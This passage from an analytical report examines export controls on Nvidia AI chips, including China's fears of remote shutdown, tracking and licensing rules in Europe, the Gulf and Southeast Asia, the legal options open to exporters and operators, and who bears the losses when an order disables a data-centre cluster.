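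China's decision to let ByteDance and Tencent have some H200s also suggests that fear of remote shutdown was not its only motive. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H20, so if one had a secret shutdown function, the other probably would too. Still, a government could reasonably accept that risk for a video app but not for a ministry, as the August 2025 guidance did. The security and industrial motives also reinforce each other, because a country that fears foreign control of its chips has another reason to subsidise its own. The sales data don't show how much of the lost revenue was due to each motive.

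The figures have been even less informative since November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason, and quotes an analyst's guess that it wanted to reassure American regulators. The halt may have had little effect, since China had already largely refused deliveries, according to the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

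There is no known reliable estimate of Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market in late 2026. Huang said in October 2025 that it had fallen from 95 percent to zero, but he was lobbying for permission to sell there at the time, and Nvidia's later sales show that the share didn't stay at zero. Some Chinese buyers still want the chips, since more than a year after the summons, Lava found B300s at internet addresses that seemed to be in China.

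### Buyers in Europe and the Gulf

European governments have worried more about American cloud services than about chips. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to put that promise in its contracts with European governments. This is the closest known contract term to a ban on remote shutdown, though it does not commit Microsoft to disobeying an order.

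In October 2025 the European Commission began scoring bidders for a cloud contract worth up to €180 million on their exposure to foreign law and foreign suppliers. France's strictest cloud certification limits how much of a provider non-European shareholders can own. These rules affect who can give orders to the company running a data centre, but they would not help much if the chipmaker could disable the centre's chips from California.

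Europe's public computing programmes have kept buying from Nvidia. JUPITER, the supercomputer that Germany inaugurated in September 2025, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. TecnoAndroid notes that European cloud companies now face practical questions about Nvidia's new tracking requirement, but no report has emerged of one refusing it.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that mandatory tracking could push buyers towards chipmakers in Europe or Israel that seem more neutral. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they feared US control through its software. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because cost also influenced those countries and governments can choose from several fighters. No European company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips, so buyers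 who resent tracking may still accept it.

Gulf buyers have accepted a good deal of American supervision. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Neither the Emirati nor the Saudi government has publicly demanded a promise that nobody will switch the chips off.

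### Southeast Asia after the November rule

The November 2026 rule required licences for most advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and Singapore and Malaysia responded by offering to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government could facilitate US checks on how companies there used the chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention*). He also said Singapore knew exactly how its data centres deployed their chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. That knowledge covers little of the trade, since buyers in Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but only 1 percent of the chips were used there.

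Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips since July 2025. Its trade ministry says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies to take them into account, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The ministry has visited data centres used by Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate but says the visits didn't clear the company. The trade minister has also said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data on power use would help check whether imported chips are running in Malaysia, because chips that are in storage or have been sent to China don't use Malaysian electricity.

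Private buyers have complained mostly about delays and lost Chinese customers. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies expects new projects to be delayed by months and says lenders won't commit money until they know when the chips will arrive. Companies that want their own chips, including publicly backed national AI projects, are more exposed than those that rent from American cloud companies. The rule may therefore push some governments towards renting, which would make it easier for a US company to cut off their access.

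No known published chip contract from Europe, the Gulf or Southeast Asia has a clause barring remote access or shutdown. Such clauses could exist in unpublished contracts, because large buyers usually keep their contracts confidential.

### Has verified location won anyone easier access?

Supporters of tracking often argue that it would allow more exports, because the US government could approve a sale to a risky country if it could check where the chips went. CSIS is sceptical of a mandate but suggests streamlined access for customers who volunteer for verification. The argument is sensible, but there is no known case of BIS easing a licence in return for verified location.

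In July 2026, BIS let the UAE's government and approved companies buy advanced chips without individual licences. BIS cited the country's defence partnership with the United States and its commitments to protect sensitive technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also cited trade and Emirati support for the war against Iran. The UAE's commitments to protect technology might include reporting where the chips are, but the stated reasons have more to do with its reliability and usefulness as an ally than with any technical check.

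BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China required exporters to show that American customers would not face shortages, describe the buyer's physical security, name certain remote users and have an American laboratory test a sample of each shipment. It did not require a location check after delivery. For chips going to China, officials seem to have cared more about who would use them than about which building they were in.

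Under the November 2026 rule, a US-owned company can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence if the supplier reports monthly on the product, quantity, destination and users. These reports record where the chips were sent, which may not be where they are now. A Malaysian-owned company can't get the same exemption by offering better reports.

Through its partner scheme in Southeast Asia, Nvidia can move customers up the queue for chips in return for their agreeing to be tracked, but it can't waive their need for a licence.

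### What companies can do before an order

An exporter can limit what it collects. If it needs to know only that a chip is in Malaysia, it can record the country rather than the building, and delete readings after a fixed period. It must still keep the records that the Export Administration Regulations require, and it can't start deleting data once it expects an investigation. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Having few records can also hurt an honest company. Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips after it came under suspicion.

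Customers can keep the location readings themselves and show them to the exporter only during an audit. A routine subpoena to the exporter then doesn't cover the readings, although it may if the exporter has a contractual right to demand them. Moving the readings to a wholly owned foreign subsidiary would rarely keep them from an American court.

For remote disabling, who holds the cryptographic keys matters more. A subsidiary without the keys can't send the command, so neither government can usefully order its staff to send it. An exporter that never builds a kill switch is in the strongest position, because none of its staff can disable the chips remotely.

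Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) advises suppliers and data-centre operators to negotiate audit rights, cooperation with official inspections, and clear grounds for suspending or ending a contract. It also suggests logging who used the chips, when and from where. A cloud operator with good logs might persuade officials to act against one tenant instead of the whole data centre. The operator could also ask the exporter to promise advance notice of any order, to agree not to disable chips remotely without the operator's consent, and to pay compensation if it breaks either promise. Few operators could get all these terms from Nvidia while its newest chips are scarce.

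Nvidia has also been asking customers for concessions. In early November, it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

### What companies can do after an order

A company that receives a subpoena should first stop deleting relevant records. It can then ask the agency to narrow the demand, perhaps to one customer or to only the country each chip is in. It can often tell the customer about the subpoena, since federal rules don't require the recipient of an ordinary grand jury subpoena to keep it secret. Prosecutors may ask it to stay quiet, and an exporter that suspects smuggling has good reason to agree, because a warning would give the smuggler time to move the chips.

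Notice before a disabling order would be more valuable to an owner, who could save its work or go to a local court. But the owner could also disconnect the chips, so officials would probably forbid notice if they could. The exporter should at least insist on a formal written order under IEEPA, which brings legal protection, and ask officials to spare customers such as hospitals.

Under the November rule, foreign operators already selling more than the permitted computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. They can use an exemption for computers that only recommend products or content if they file the required report. The supplier must warn its customers that a later change of use could require a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

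An operator might challenge the rule itself. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has authority for all of it, partly because of the agency's earlier advice on cloud computing. The argument is respectable, but a foreign operator would face the limits on suing BIS and might need the agency's goodwill the next time it ordered chips. According to TechRadar, Nvidia has chosen to follow the rule worldwide and support legislation that would give it a firmer legal basis.

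| Company | Before an order | After an order |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Collect less data; decide whether to hold a disabling key; write government orders into contracts | Keep relevant records; seek a narrower, written order; tell customers if the law allows |
| Foreign subsidiary | Find out which data local law lets it send; avoid holding disabling keys | Ask local authorities for permission; refuse instructions that would be a crime locally |
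| Foreign cloud operator | Check tenants' owners; keep access logs; negotiate notice and compensation | Apply for a licence; isolate the suspected tenant; ask a local court for an injunction |

### Why an American shield can fail abroad

IEEPA's protection from lawsuits binds American courts, but courts in London or Kuala Lumpur use their own rules to decide which country's law governs a dispute.

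In January 1986 President Reagan used IEEPA to freeze Libyan assets, including deposits at American banks' foreign branches. A Libyan state bank sued one of those banks, Bankers Trust, in London for its money. The High Court ruled in 1987 that English law governed the London account and that the American freeze did not excuse Bankers Trust from paying, so it had to pay about $292 million.

English law can excuse a company from a contractual duty that is illegal in the place where the contract requires the company to perform it. This might protect an exporter that stopped providing support it was required to provide from California. It would be less likely to protect an exporter that sent a command disabling a machine in Malaysia.

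The exporter can reduce the risk by requiring customers to agree to California law and courts, but the clause binds only the companies that accept it, and a foreign judge may not apply it to a claim for deliberate damage. An American court would probably refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against the exporter for obeying an IEEPA order. The exporter therefore risks losing roughly the property, bank accounts and unpaid invoices it has abroad.

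### Who pays for a disabled cluster

Suppose the hypothetical Malaysian operator is honest this time and has kept all 8,000 of its chips in Johor. The chips cost $280 million, and the operator borrowed $196 million of that through a four-year loan at 10 percent interest, secured by the servers. A Chinese-owned company rents 500 chips, too few to need a licence, a Malaysian bank rents 1,000, and other tenants rent the rest. All the tenants pay $2.50 per chip per hour.

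US officials conclude that the Chinese-owned tenant is working for the Chinese military, and the president orders the exporter under IEEPA to stop the tenant's computing. The exporter can't tell which chips the tenant is using, so it disables all 8,000, which stay off for 90 days.

The operator's lost rent is easy to calculate:

8,000 chips × $2.50 × 24 hours × 90 days = $43.2 million

The operator would first look to its contract with the exporter, which probably excludes liability for lost profits and may excuse anything done under a government order. If the contract specifies California law and courts, the IEEPA defence would probably defeat the operator's claim.

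A claim in Malaysia under local law would be stronger. Malaysian sales law, like English law, normally implies a promise that the buyer will enjoy "quiet possession" of the goods. In *Rubicon Computer Systems v. United Paints* (2000), an English court held that a supplier broke that promise by putting a time lock on a computer system it had sold. That supplier acted in a payment dispute and had no government order, so the case isn't decisive, but a Malaysian judge might well find it persuasive. The operator could also claim that the exporter had deliberately interfered with its property. The contract's exclusions might still limit what the operator could recover.

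The Malaysian bank has no contract with the exporter, so it would seek compensation from the operator. It has lost 90 days of service worth $5.4 million in rent, and perhaps much more if its fraud checks stopped working. Cloud contracts commonly limit compensation to a refund or credit, so the bank may have to bear the rest. It could sue the exporter for negligence, but courts in countries with English-style law are reluctant to compensate someone for purely financial losses when their own property wasn't damaged.

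The Chinese-owned tenant might also demand a refund. The operator could resist if the tenant had lied about its work or its owners, and might try to recover the other tenants' losses from it. Collecting the money would be harder, particularly if the tenant's assets were in China.

Meanwhile the operator owes its lender about $5.7 million a month, or $17 million over the 90 days, and still has to pay for the building. The landlord may also replace the operator rather than wait. Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended the company's contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer.

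If the operator misses a payment, the lender can try to take the servers, but nobody will pay much for chips that don't work. Since November 2026 the lender would also generally need a BIS licence to sell them within Malaysia, unless it found an American-owned buyer. The lender can't usually sue the exporter in its own name, so it would want the operator to have assigned it any claims against the exporter when the loan was made. The lender could also have required a cash reserve. A reserve of three months' loan payments would have prevented a default here, at a cost of about 9 percent of the loan.

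Under ordinary contract terms, most of the loss would fall on the operator and then on the lender, though neither was at fault. The operator would lose most if it had promised its tenants uninterrupted service but accepted a clause excusing the exporter for obeying a government order. It could fix this mismatch by using the same definition of a government order in both contracts, but its tenants would then bear more of the loss and would probably want lower rent.
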